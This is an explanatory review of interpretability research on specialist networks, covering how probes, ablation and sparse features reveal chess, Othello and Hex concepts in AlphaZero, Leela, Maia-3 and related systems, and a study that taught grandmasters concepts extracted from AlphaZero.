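# Human-interpretable concepts inside specialist game and science networks

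## What does it mean to find a human concept inside a neural network?

Some neural networks are trained only on data from one domain to do one job, such as choosing chess moves, predicting the next move in a game of Othello, or filling in gaps in protein sequences. Researchers who examine the intermediate numbers these networks compute often find information that experts in the field would recognise, for example whether a king is in danger or where a protein binds another molecule. This work is part of interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally. It also bears on whether narrow training produces skills useful for one task or representations general enough to support others.

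AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the company DeepMind, is the most puzzling case because it learned chess without any human games. Earlier networks in which people had found familiar concepts had learned from human text or human-labeled photographs, so they might simply have copied our categories. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave AlphaZero no chess knowledge except the rules, and it learned by playing against itself, starting from random moves. It overtook the champion engine Stockfish after about four hours of training and later lost none of the 100 games in a match between them. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, could still identify many human chess ideas from its internal numbers.

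### The networks and their training

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes many weighted sums of them, applies a simple fixed operation (often replacing negative results with zero) and passes the new list on. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The numbers the layers produce are called activations, and they change with the input.

The AlphaZero network that McGrath and colleagues studied takes as input the current chess position and the seven before it, coded as 119 grids of 8 by 8 numbers. The input passes through twenty layers, each with 16,384 activations, or 256 for every square of the board. Each layer adds its own results to a copy of the previous layer's. It combines numbers only from nearby squares, so the network needs several layers to work out a bishop's line across the whole board. The network then outputs a probability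 for each possible next move (the policy output) and an estimate of who will win (the value output).

When AlphaZero plays, a separate program surrounds the network. This external search (Monte Carlo tree search, in AlphaZero's case) tries out sequences of moves from the current position and calls the network on each new position it reaches. It favours moves with a high policy probability and good values so far, and moves it has tried less often. In McGrath and colleagues' training runs it made 800 such trials before each move. Because the search checks the network's suggestions against their consequences, it tends to choose better than the policy output alone, and self-play turns that gap into a lesson. Suppose the search divided its trials among the possible moves in proportions π, and the game ended with result z (+1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss). Training then adjusts the weights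 to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ

where v is the network's value estimate, pₐ is its probability for move a, and the sum runs over all moves. A further small term discourages large weights. The network thus learns to predict results and to imitate its own search. Nothing in the formula refers to bishops or king safety.

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine with the same division between network and search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) examines a version whose network takes a single board position and outputs move probabilities and the chances of a win, draw or loss. The network is a transformer, the design behind most language models. It handles the 64 squares as a language model handles words, and each square's activations can draw on those of any other square. Without the external search, the network still plays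 at a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess.

The third network plays Othello, a game in which each new disc flips the enemy discs it traps. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on lists of moves, written as square names, to predict the next move. The training did not reward winning. After training on 20 million games of random legal play, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

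Whether finding a concept in a network counts as a discovery depends on the network's input. The chess networks receive the board, so finding a rook's position in their activations would be unsurprising. The Othello network receives only the moves, and it would have to compute every flip to represent which discs are black. The board is therefore a concept worth looking for in that network.

### Turning an idea into something measurable

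"King safety" is too vague to search for in a list of 16,384 numbers. McGrath and colleagues therefore define a concept as a function that assigns a number to every input. One of their simplest is

c(x) = 1 if the side to move in position x has both its bishops, and 0 otherwise.

Other concepts take a range of values. Stockfish 8 contains hand-written functions that score a position for king safety, threats or how freely the pieces can move. The team used these functions unchanged, along with 116 concepts of its own. Under this definition, the method cannot find a chess idea that nobody can write as a program, or anything useful in the network that people have no name for.

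To look for a concept, researchers train a probe, a small model that predicts the concept's value from the activations of one layer while the network itself stays frozen. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), an influential early example came from Alain and Bengio in 2017, who used linear classifiers to compare a network's layers. A linear probe computes only a weighted sum:

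g(h) = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Here h₁ to hₙ are the activations, and fitting sets the weights w and the constant b to bring g(h) as close as possible to c(x). McGrath and colleagues fitted their probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. They then tested each probe on positions they had not used to fit it.

The usual score for a concept with a range of values is r², which compares the probe's squared errors with those of a lazy rival that always guesses the average:

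r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

If four positions have mobility scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8, the average is 5, and the squared distances from it are 9, 1, 1 and 9, which add up to 20. A probe that predicts 3, 4, 5 and 8 has squared errors of 1, 0, 1 and 0, which add up to 2, so its r² is 1 − 2/20 = 0.9. A perfect probe would score 1, and one that always predicted the average would score 0. For yes-or-no concepts, McGrath and colleagues used equal numbers of yes and no examples and rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1.

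### What a probe score has to beat

A probe may reach an r² of 0.9 for reasons unrelated to what the network learned. Fitting the same probe to the raw input is one way to check. A pawn count is already a weighted sum of the input grids, so we learn nothing about layers 1 to 10 when a probe reads it from layer 10. No layer can add information about the position, but layers can change the form of what the input contains. McGrath and colleagues compare this to an encrypted photograph, which contains as much information as the original but is useless to look at. If a concept is hard to read from the input and easy to read from layer 10, the network has made it accessible.

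Even untrained layers, though, mix the input into thousands of new combinations, some of which will help a probe by luck. Researchers therefore run a second check by training a probe on a copy of the network with random weights. Jenner and colleagues' probe predicted a future move from Leela's activations with 92% accuracy, while the same kind of probe reached 15% on a randomly initialised copy.

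The probe may also learn to compute the concept instead of reading it from the network. To test for this, researchers retrain the probe with random labels in place of the concept's values. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of interpretability methods, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call the difference between accuracy on the real labels and accuracy on the random ones the probe's selectivity. They also recommend using the simplest probe that works, since a powerful enough one can compute the concept from partial information or even fit noise.

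Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, goes further and argues that a raw score has no fixed meaning at all. Garg sets each score between a floor, which is what simple facts about the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is the best that anyone could do with the whole input. The informative number is the share of the gap that the probe recovers:

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg tried this on scGPT, a network trained on gene activity in single cells, with a target that depends partly on how much a gene's activity varies between cells. On one dataset the probe scored 0.81, but a simple measure of how deeply each cell had been sequenced set a floor of 0.60. On another the probe scored 0.57, with a floor of 0.13. The shares recovered were nearly equal, at 57% and 52%. Few probing studies report such a floor, and it is fair to ask for one when a study reports only a single high score.

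Low scores can also be misleading. McGrath and colleagues imagine a network with one activation per square that switches on when the enemy queen can be captured there. Together, these activations contain all the information about whether the queen can be captured. But a probe penalized for using many weights will keep only the squares where queens are most often captured, so its r² will be below 1.

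### Decodable is not the same as used

A concept that passes all the controls is decodable, meaning a probe can read it from the network, but the network's output may not depend on it. Later layers may not use the information, or the probe may be detecting something that is only correlated with the concept. McGrath and colleagues say their probes cannot distinguish a concept from its correlates.

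*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) shows that how well a probe can read information from a network can differ widely from how much the network uses it. Huang and Chang tested an image network trained to count simple shapes. In its last layers, a probe could read the total count from the patches containing shapes with over 90% accuracy, yet swapping those activations for ones from a different picture left the network's answer unchanged. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly on the same patches, but swapping in the activations of a shape from a two-shape picture changed the network's answer for a one-shape picture from 1 to 2. The network was small and the pictures artificial, but one clear case is enough to show that a probe score can't be treated as a measure of use.

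Huang and Chang used activation patching. The experimenter runs the network on one input, saves some activations, then runs it on a slightly different input and overwrites some of the activations with the saved ones. If the output changes, the saved activations carried information that affects it. What the test can detect depends on the choice of the second input. Jenner and colleagues change a single piece or square in a way that alters the best move but barely affects a weaker network. If they had used an unrelated position instead, nearly every activation would have differed, and they could not have linked the result to anything in particular.

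Ablation is blunter: set part of the computation to zero and see what is lost. A refined version removes only the direction that a probe has found. If w is the list of probe weights, the edited activations are

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

after which that probe has nothing left to read. Elazar and colleagues introduced this test in 2021 as amnesic probing and found that a probe's accuracy need not track how much the task depends on the information, a result that *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) takes as its starting point. A large loss after ablation is good evidence of use. No loss proves less, because the network may hold a second copy elsewhere.

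Steering means adding a direction to the activations, instead of removing one, and checking whether the output changes as expected for that concept. Li and colleagues did something similar with the Othello network. They altered its activations until their probe decoded a different board, then checked whether the network's predicted moves were legal on that board. This test is demanding because the output must change in a particular way, not just get worse. However, a large change can produce activations unlike any the network computes for itself, and its behaviour then may reveal little about normal play.

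These methods all begin with a concept somebody already had in mind. Sparse features start from the activations. Single activations often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second, auxiliary network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each list of activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. In symbols, it minimises

‖h − Dz‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

where the columns of D are the directions, z holds the amount of each, and λ sets the price of using many. (A transcoder is a close relative that reproduces what a layer does to its input, not the activations at one point.) People then look at the inputs that activate a feature most and give it a name. The name is a guess. Barez and colleagues list the known troubles: features change when the autoencoder is retrained from a different random start, some split or duplicate one another, and some have no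 effect on the output. A feature called "trapped bishop" needs ablation or steering as much as any probe direction does.

Chess experiments usually report the effect of such interventions in log odds. If the network assigns probability p to a move, the move's log odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%. Lowering the log odds by 1.5 multiplies the odds by e^−1.5, or about 0.22, so a move that started at 50% falls to 0.22 / 1.22, or 18%. A move that started at 90% falls to 67%. Log odds are useful because they measure changes on the same scale whether or not the network was nearly certain beforehand.

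### Two readings of narrow training

Suppose a probe can decode king safety from a chess network, the controls do not match the probe's result, and removing the direction makes the network's moves worse. These results still leave open whether training has produced self-contained skills or general representations. Self-contained skills would be a large stock of detectors and responses, each useful only for the sort of position on which it was trained. General representations would capture how the game works, support many skills at once, and be usable on tasks the training never included. A high r² for king safety does not distinguish the two possibilities, because it would be expected under either.

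Ablation can test whether skills are separate inside a network. If removing the components behind one skill leaves the others intact, the skills are separate. If unrelated abilities also fail, they share components. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) gives two reasons why skills may be hard to separate. A network may be able to learn some skills only after more basic ones, which would make broad training necessary even for a narrow ability, and skills may be spread across components that can't be removed cleanly. Sharing components is also weaker evidence of a shared concept than it seems, because a network with limited space can use the same activations for unrelated skills.

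Another test is to give the network unfamiliar inputs. A network that represents the Othello board and its rules should keep predicting legal moves in positions unlike any in its training games. One that relies on what Li and colleagues call surface statistics, a long list of correlations between moves, should start predicting illegal moves where those correlations no longer hold.

The most direct evidence would come from training a network on one task, training it further on another, and comparing it with a network of the same architecture that starts the second task from random weights. If the first network needed clearly less data or reached a better final result, that would favour general representations, and no gain would favour self-contained skills. The comparison is essential because a large network can often learn the new task from scratch. AlphaZero's success at chess, shogi and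 Go is not evidence of transfer, because Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game. It shows that one algorithm can learn all three games, but not whether anything learned in one would help in another.

Agreement between independently trained networks is suggestive evidence at best. Barez and colleagues find reasonable support for the claim that such networks learn similar algorithms, but much less for the claim that their internal representations match. If every chess network develops a measure of king safety, playing chess well probably requires one, but that does not make the measure useful for anything else. A representation could be general within chess, serving every skill the game involves, and still serve none outside it.

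## Which human chess concepts does AlphaZero learn?

Probes can detect many familiar chess ideas in AlphaZero's activations, including checks, mate threats, mobility and king safety. McGrath and colleagues, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for 209 concepts. They took 93 from the evaluation code of Stockfish 8, which scores twelve aspects of a position, such as material (the value of the pieces on the board), space and passed pawns, and combines them into a total. Each score has several versions, for the two sides and for different phases of the game. The team wrote the other 116, most of which are narrower, such as whether a knight attacks two valuable pieces at once, or how many pawns have no friendly pawn on a neighbouring file.

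The team trained a separate probe for every concept at each of the network's twenty layers, and repeated this for copies of the network saved at different points in training. AlphaZero trained for a million steps, each adjusting the weights using 4,096 positions. The probes always used the same set of positions from human games. AlphaZero's own games change as it improves, so if the probes had used those, a score might have risen only because the concept had become easier to detect in the positions.

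McGrath and colleagues show the results in "what-when-where" plots. Each plot covers one concept (what) and shows the probe's score as height over the training step (when) and the layer (where). Two edges of the plot serve as two of the usual controls, since layer 0 is the raw input and step 0 is the network with random weights. If the network has learned to compute a concept, the probe should score low along both edges and high somewhere inside.

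### What the probes found

The r² for Stockfish's total score is very low early in training and starts to climb substantially after 16,000 steps. From 64,000 steps onwards it exceeds 0.75 after ten layers, and it levels off at about 128,000 steps. Many other concepts are hard to read from the network until about 32,000 steps. After that, accuracy rises steeply over the first ten layers and stays flat over the last ten, so most of the computation relevant to these concepts seems to happen in the first half of the network. A second training run from different random weights produced very similar plots.

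The total score is weaker evidence than it looks. It estimates which side stands better, and AlphaZero's value output is trained to predict who will win. Two accurate estimates of the same positions will mostly agree, however each is computed. The narrower concepts tell us more because the training objective doesn't directly include them.

One of these is the mate threat, which means that the opponent could give checkmate in one move if it were their turn. The probe's accuracy for this concept keeps rising through the later layers. Detecting mate threats in general requires working out the opponent's moves and their consequences, so McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network looks at least one move ahead without help from the external search. However, the probe could also be detecting the network's recognition of common mating patterns. Jenner and colleagues' experiments on Leela are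 a stronger test of look-ahead.

In well-trained networks, the scores for three concepts peak in an early layer and then drop sharply: threats, Stockfish's material term, and imbalance, which compares combinations of pieces, such as two bishops against a bishop and a knight. The network may use this information and then discard it, or it may recode it in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover. The drop for material may also occur because AlphaZero values material differently from Stockfish, as chess writers had already argued from its games. Stockfish's material term depends on the position as well as on the number of pieces. A simpler measure, the difference between the two sides' piece totals at fixed values, gets easier to read with depth. So the network appears to represent which side is ahead in pieces while moving away from Stockfish's valuation of them.

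The probes failed to detect some concepts, most of them involving pawns. The probe for the number of pawns on the same colour of square as a player's bishop scored low even at its best, and scores for a few other concepts stayed near zero throughout. McGrath and colleagues suspect that their method is the cause, because the limit on the probe's weights may most affect concepts involving pawns, which usually outnumber the other pieces. These failures are therefore weak evidence that AlphaZero ignores pawn structure.

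The team also looked for patterns without a list of concepts. They approximated the 256 activations for each square as a sum of 36 shared patterns, or factors, with nonnegative weights, and examined where each factor was strong on the board. In the first layer, one factor marks squares that a piece can reach diagonally, up to three squares away, because longer moves take more layers to compute. A factor in the third layer counts how many enemy pieces can move to each square, which would help in working out exchanges. The team could not explain most factors in the later layers.

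The second half of the network, where the choice of move develops, therefore remains largely unexplained. Its layers may select moves using information already computed, or they may represent concepts missing from the list. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* searches for concepts that people do not yet have.

### Errors with a common cause

A probe's mistakes can also be informative. McGrath and colleagues examined the 0.05% of test positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score at layer 10 of the fully trained network made its largest errors. In twelve of these positions, the probe rated White's chances much higher than Stockfish did, and in all twelve White could capture Black's queen.

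The probable cause is a difference between the two programs' searches. Halfway through an exchange of queens, White may be down a queen but about to take Black's. Stockfish's evaluation code does not have to account for this, because its search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle, so its network has to account for the recapture. The probe had to predict Stockfish's score from activations that already seem to include the recapture.

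Twelve positions are a small sample, and the team did not test the explanation by changing the activations. But positions where a queen can be captured are rare, so random errors would be unlikely to share this feature. The team reports that this was the first combination of concept, layer and checkpoint it tried, and that it did not adjust the cutoff.

### Which concepts track the network's evaluation?

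To see which concepts go along with AlphaZero's estimate of who will win, McGrath and colleagues worked in the opposite direction from a probe and predicted the value output from the concepts. They fitted the formula

v̂(x) = tanh(w₁c₁(x) + w₂c₂(x) + … + wₙcₙ(x) + b)

where the c's are the values of human concepts in position x, v̂ is the predicted value output, and tanh squeezes the sum into the range from −1 to 1. A large weight means that the concept helps to predict the network's evaluation when the others are already in the formula.

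They first used only the differences in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. Beginners learn that a knight or bishop is worth about three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. After 128,000 training steps, the fitted weights, measured in pawns, had settled close to conventional values like these, although no one had given the network those values.

The team then used six of Stockfish's broader terms, scaled so that their weights were comparable. The version that McGrath and colleagues published in PNAS in 2022 combines three training runs. In it, material and space are the first terms whose weights clearly differ from zero, at 2,000 steps. The weights for king safety, threats and mobility do so only after 8,000 steps and do not grow much until 32,000, when probes also begin to predict these concepts well. Imbalance hardly matters at any stage, which fits its disappearance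 from the late layers. In the 2021 version, material emerged at 16,000 steps and space emerged late. The exact order seems to depend on the analysis, but material comes before king safety and mobility in both versions.

These weights still reflect correlations. If king safety and threats tend to rise and fall together, the fit can assign one of them weight that belongs to the other. A good fit also does not mean that the network computes its evaluation by adding up these terms.

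Kramnik's assessment of how AlphaZero improved roughly matches the order the regression gives. Before seeing the other results, he studied games between versions saved at 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 steps. He thought the first version had only a crude grasp of material, and that the second won all 100 of their games because its grasp was solid. He thought the main improvement by 64,000 steps was in king safety, and that by 128,000 steps the network was much better at telling which attacks would succeed.

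Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics before long-term positional play. The team tested this by having different versions play 1,000 games from sharp, tactical openings and 1,000 from quiet ones. On the Elo scale, the usual measure of chess strength, the 64,000-step version was stronger than the 32,000-step version by an estimated 365 points in the tactical openings and 343 in the quiet ones. The 22-point difference fits Kramnik's view but is too small to confirm it.

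### AlphaZero and the history of openings

If AlphaZero acquires human concepts, it might also be expected to repeat the history of human chess. Its opening moves suggest that it does not. McGrath and colleagues measured the variety of first moves by their entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of each possible move. White has twenty legal first moves. If all are equally likely, H is 4.32 bits, and if one is certain, H is 0.

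The entropy of AlphaZero's policy for the first move fell from 4.32 bits to an average of 2.86 after a million training steps, which is about as much variety as an even choice among seven moves. Human first moves instead became more varied over time. In recorded games from 1400 to 1800, their entropy was only 0.33 bits, because nearly everyone began by advancing the king's pawn two squares (1. e4). By the end of the twentieth century, it had risen to 1.87 bits among top players, equivalent to an even choice among nearly four moves.

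The comparison is rough. Only 135 of the recorded human games date from before 1800. Databases also mostly preserve experts' games, while AlphaZero's record includes games from early in training, when it played like a beginner. In addition, AlphaZero's self-play adds random noise to encourage exploration, which keeps some probability on every move.

AlphaZero's opening preferences stayed almost even for 25,000 training steps and then changed quickly. Four popular replies to 1. e4 together held 20% of the probability at first, as expected if all twenty possible replies were equally likely, and about 80% by 60,000 steps. Many concepts became readable in the network during the same period. Perhaps the network had to represent material and mobility before it could distinguish good openings from bad, but the team did not test whether one change caused the other.

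Separate training runs did not always produce the same preferences. In the Ruy Lopez, a classic opening, Black's main third moves are the pawn move 3…a6 and the Berlin defence, 3…Nf6. Of four fully trained AlphaZero networks, two gave the Berlin a probability of about 90%, while the other two gave it less than 8% and preferred 3…a6. Grandmasters long considered the Berlin slightly worse, until Kramnik championed it. Experts now rate the two moves as about equal, so neither preference is a mistake. In the two runs that the team compared in full, concepts appeared at very similar times and places, so networks can share concepts and still play differently.

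### How far does the evidence go?

McGrath and colleagues used Stockfish's code as the standard for most of the broad concepts, but no grandmaster or other engine evaluates positions exactly as Stockfish does. This matters most for a concept like threats, which combines detecting threats with assigning a value to each one. The probes score relatively low on threats but do well on more specific questions, such as whether a player can capture the enemy queen, so AlphaZero may detect the same threats as Stockfish but value them differently.

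Changing a position so that only one concept changes would separate that concept from its correlates, but this is difficult in chess. For example, if a rook attacks a queen that stands directly in front of its king, moving the queen away removes the chance to capture it but also puts the king in check. Changing the network's activations directly would avoid this problem, but McGrath and colleagues did not try it, so their study does not show whether AlphaZero uses the concepts it encodes.

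Some of a probe's accuracy may also come from arrangements of pieces that recur in standard chess. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) tested six strategic concepts in a chess transformer using Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row and so disrupts memorised opening patterns. With all three probing methods, probes trained on standard chess were less accurate on Chess960 positions. For several concepts, probes trained only on Chess960 did even worse, so the mismatch between training and test positions cannot fully explain the drop. The transformer is not AlphaZero, but the result is a reason to doubt that high accuracy on human games always reflects an abstract concept.

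Outside researchers could not repeat the AlphaZero study directly because DeepMind did not release the network. In *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2023) instead studied a family of Leela Chess Zero networks, which have almost the same design and were also trained by self-play. They probed twelve checkpoints for eight yes-or-no concepts, including checks, mate threats, doubled pawns and attacks on either queen, with random labels as a control. The results closely resembled AlphaZero's, so the original findings are unlikely to be a quirk of DeepMind's system, at least for simple concepts. The replication did not include Stockfish's broader evaluation terms, and they could not match the two systems' training times because the number of games behind each checkpoint varied.

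*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studies a later, transformer-based Leela network. It extracts a choice of moves from every layer and reports that the preferences for Stockfish's concepts in these choices fluctuate up to layer 5, then stay fairly steady from layer 6 to layer 10.

### Does a network use the concepts it encodes? Evidence from Hex

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022), done at about the same time as the AlphaZero work, tested both whether networks that play the board game Hex encode concepts and whether they act on them. In Hex, two players take turns filling cells, and each tries to build an unbroken chain between two opposite sides of the board. The study used publicly available AlphaZero-style agents trained on a 9 by 9 board.

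They chose nine concepts that Hex players teach, each a recognisable pattern of cells. The simplest is the bridge, in which two pieces of one colour do not touch but have two empty cells between them, either of which would connect them. If the opponent fills one, the player fills the other, so the connection is safe.

For each concept, the team generated 2,500 boards, some with the pattern and some with the same pieces scattered. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same random way, which keeps all the information but destroys the patterns that matter in Hex. For most concepts, the probes did much better on the real boards than on the shuffled ones. The gap was smaller for two edge patterns that were easy to detect in either case.

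The team then built positions in which the agent had to complete the pattern or lose. By the end of training, the agent could use all seven helpful patterns to win. The other two concepts describe cells that a player should leave empty, because filling them cannot change the result. The agent did less well on these concepts and still filled such cells in 25% of the tests.

That failure does not necessarily reflect a lack of knowledge. The training formula rewards winning, however many moves it takes, so a wasted move in a won game is not penalized. In one endgame where the agent already had a guaranteed win, it took more moves than it needed in 49 of 100 continuations. A concept can matter to people but be of little use for the task a network was trained on.

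Lovering and colleagues also found how concepts probably enter the network. During training, the agent started to pass the tests with search before its policy output could pass them alone, and its behaviour began to improve before the probes' accuracy did. The search seems to find a useful pattern by trying out moves, and the network then learns it because training makes the policy output imitate the search. This would explain how self-play can produce a human concept without human examples, because people and the search both find what works under the same rules.

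The agents even had to learn which cells touch, because their network receives the board as a plain list of cells. The team compared the first-layer weights attached to each cell and found that, three-quarters of the way through training, the cells with the most similar weights were nearly always neighbours on the board. This structure emerged only after the agents had begun to improve on the tests.

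Patterns that could win the game at once were easiest to read from the last layers, while patterns that would help only later were easiest to read from the middle layers. Lovering and colleagues see a similar division in the AlphaZero plots, where check is best represented in higher layers and material in lower ones.

The Hex study comes closer than the chess probes to showing that an agent uses the concepts it encodes, but the team never altered an encoded concept to see whether the agent's move changed, so the study does not connect the encoded concepts to the agent's play. In all of the winning tests, the agent must also stop an opponent who is about to complete a chain. An agent that had learned only to block might pass many of them, although the tested agent's scores did differ somewhat between patterns.

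### Sparse features in Maia-3

More recent work has looked for chess concepts without starting from a list of them. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) introduce a transformer design that keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. They used it to build Maia-3, which predicts the moves that people of different strengths will play. Maia-3 learned from human games on Lichess, so finding human concepts in it is less surprising than finding them in AlphaZero. But it gives a much more detailed view of what those concepts look like inside a network.

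Monroe and colleagues trained a transcoder on two of the middle layers of an early version of Maia-3 and got 8,192 sparse features. They looked at the squares where each feature was most active. One feature responds to an enemy knight that a bishop has pinned, another to an enemy king in danger of checkmate on its back row, and another to squares from which a knight could give check. Some features are more specific than anything in the AlphaZero study, such as one that responds to a square for the knight in Queen's Gambit positions.

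To avoid showing only the best examples, Monroe and colleagues describe the first features in the transcoder's arbitrary order. They mark six of the 38 captioned features "not interpretable", and others are mixtures, such as one that responds either to a rook in the corner or to a possible move by a central pawn. A high proportion of the features make sense, but the proportion is probably lower across the whole network, since the team chose these layers partly because they were the easiest to interpret in early tests. The team calls the results preliminary. They named the features by looking at examples and did not report removing any to see whether Maia-3's predictions changed.

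Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, did carry out ablations on Maia-3. The network takes a player's Elo rating as an input, so Litman could raise the skill level it imitates without changing any weights. At each of nineteen ratings from 700 to 2500, Litman removed the network's 128 attention heads one at a time. (An attention head is a component that lets one square's activations draw on those of others.) For each move, this gave the average depth of the components that affected its score:

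average depth = Σ (layer × effect) / Σ effect

If half the total effect came from layer 2 and half from layer 5, the average depth would be 3.5.

Litman focused on forks that attack the king and queen together. From the lowest rating to the highest, the average depth rose by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for pawn, bishop and rook forks. Part of this increase is not specific to forks, since even blunders moved 0.2 to 0.3 layers deeper. Knight forks shifted the most among the moves Litman compared.

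Litman also edited the boards so that the same knight move gave check without attacking the queen, or attacked the queen without giving check. The shifts were 0.40 and 0.34 layers, a total of 0.74, compared with 0.86 for the full fork in the same positions. The network therefore seems to treat a fork as more than a check plus an attack on the queen, though there is no strong reason to expect shifts in depth to be additive. Each ablation removes a whole attention head, so the experiment shows which heads affect a forking move, but not whether any of them represents the idea of a fork.

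## Can people learn new chess concepts from AlphaZero?

A probe can only detect a concept that somebody has already defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to extract concepts from AlphaZero that strong players do not have and teach them to four leading grandmasters. All four found AlphaZero's move more often after the lesson than before. But the study had no comparison group, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the new concepts.

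### Finding a concept without a label

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge, which is information that helps with some task, with anything irrelevant removed. They assume that each concept corresponds to a direction in a layer's activations, given by a list of weights v, one for each activation. As in a linear probe, the weighted sum v·z measures how strongly the concept is present when the activations are z. But they had no known values of the concept to fit, so they used AlphaZero's preferences between lines of play to find v.

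From any position, AlphaZero's search settles on a best line and also explores lines that it rates lower. If the best line carries out some idea, that idea should be more strongly present there than in a worse line. The method therefore looks for weights that satisfy

v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ for every step t

where zₜ⁺ stands for the activations t steps into the best line, and zₜ⁻ for those t steps into a worse one. Of all the lists of weights that qualify, it takes the one with the smallest total Σ|vᵢ|, which leaves most weights at zero. Suppose a layer had only three activations, with values 2, 5 and 1 in the best line and 4, 1 and 1 in the worse one. A weight of 1 on the second activation and 0 on the others would be enough, since 5 is more than 1. (A list of zeros also satisfies the inequality as written, so a working version has to demand some gap between the two sides.)

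For plans that aim to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed. The team ignored pairs of lines that the search rated about equal, because the choice between them may be arbitrary. It also compared the best line with worse lines that branch off from it a few moves later, which rules out some directions that fit the first comparison by chance.

To check the approach, the team applied it to familiar concepts with labelled positions, and it recovered them from relatively little data. To find new concepts, the team used positions from AlphaZero's own games where two versions of the network, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. A concept that distinguishes two such strong versions probably emerged late in training, so it is unlikely to be basic.

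### Which candidates are useful and new?

One position gives far fewer inequalities than a layer has activations, so many directions will satisfy the inequalities, and some will be meaningless in other positions. The team filtered these out by keeping only concepts that it could teach to another network.

For each candidate, the team collected prototypes, which are other positions where the same direction separates AlphaZero's best line from a worse one. The student had to be an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's top move on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. This requirement alone eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The team then trained the student to imitate the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest.

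Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. In the examples the team reports, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes brought a student to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. But the students trained on prototypes also did better on random positions. The prototypes seem to be better training material in general, so not all of the gain comes from one specific idea.

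Measuring novelty is harder, because almost any chess idea resembles an older one once somebody describes it. The team compared how AlphaZero's network responds to its own games and to grandmasters' games. Activations in the last layer of the network's main body varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. The raw inputs varied in nearly the same number of directions for both (728 for AlphaZero's games and 730 for the human games). This suggested that AlphaZero's games contain something that human games lack, although more varied activations don't necessarily mean more ideas.

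The team then found the main directions of variation in each set of games and tried to rebuild each candidate v from the first k of them:

novelty = (error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games)

Each error is the squared distance between v and its best reconstruction. A candidate passed only if its score was positive for every k the team tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. At these rates, about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates would survive both filters.

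The novelty score measures what appears in games, and grandmasters may know ideas that they seldom play. They might consider a plan too risky in a timed game, or never reach a position that calls for it. A positive score is therefore good evidence that an idea is more typical of AlphaZero's play than of human play, but only weak evidence that no grandmaster has thought of it.

### Teaching four grandmasters

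Lichess' *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a chess analyst's commentary on the study, names the four players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts, and no two had the same set.

The players first solved four puzzles for each concept, giving a move and their reasons. They then had a fixed amount of time to study the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred move and some of the lines from its search. Finally, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The team randomly divided the puzzles between the first and last phases and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to.

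An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, which is only indirect evidence that the player understood the idea. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a review of 84 recent families of chess studies, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) warn that choosing a strong move does not in itself show that a player planned ahead.

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the version that appeared in the journal PNAS in 2025, gives these results:

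| Grandmaster | Correct before the lesson | Correct after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Nearly half of the extra correct answers came from the first player. The fourth player's gain is uncertain because the PNAS version lists it as 6 percentage points, but the counts in that version give 9.

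Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12, and the team calls it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small. By the usual formula, it should be at least 0.32 for eight gains, three ties and two losses with a net gain of eleven puzzles. The average gain could still be significant, but by a much narrower margin. If gains and losses had been equally likely, the chance of at least eight gains among the ten concepts that changed would have been about 5%.

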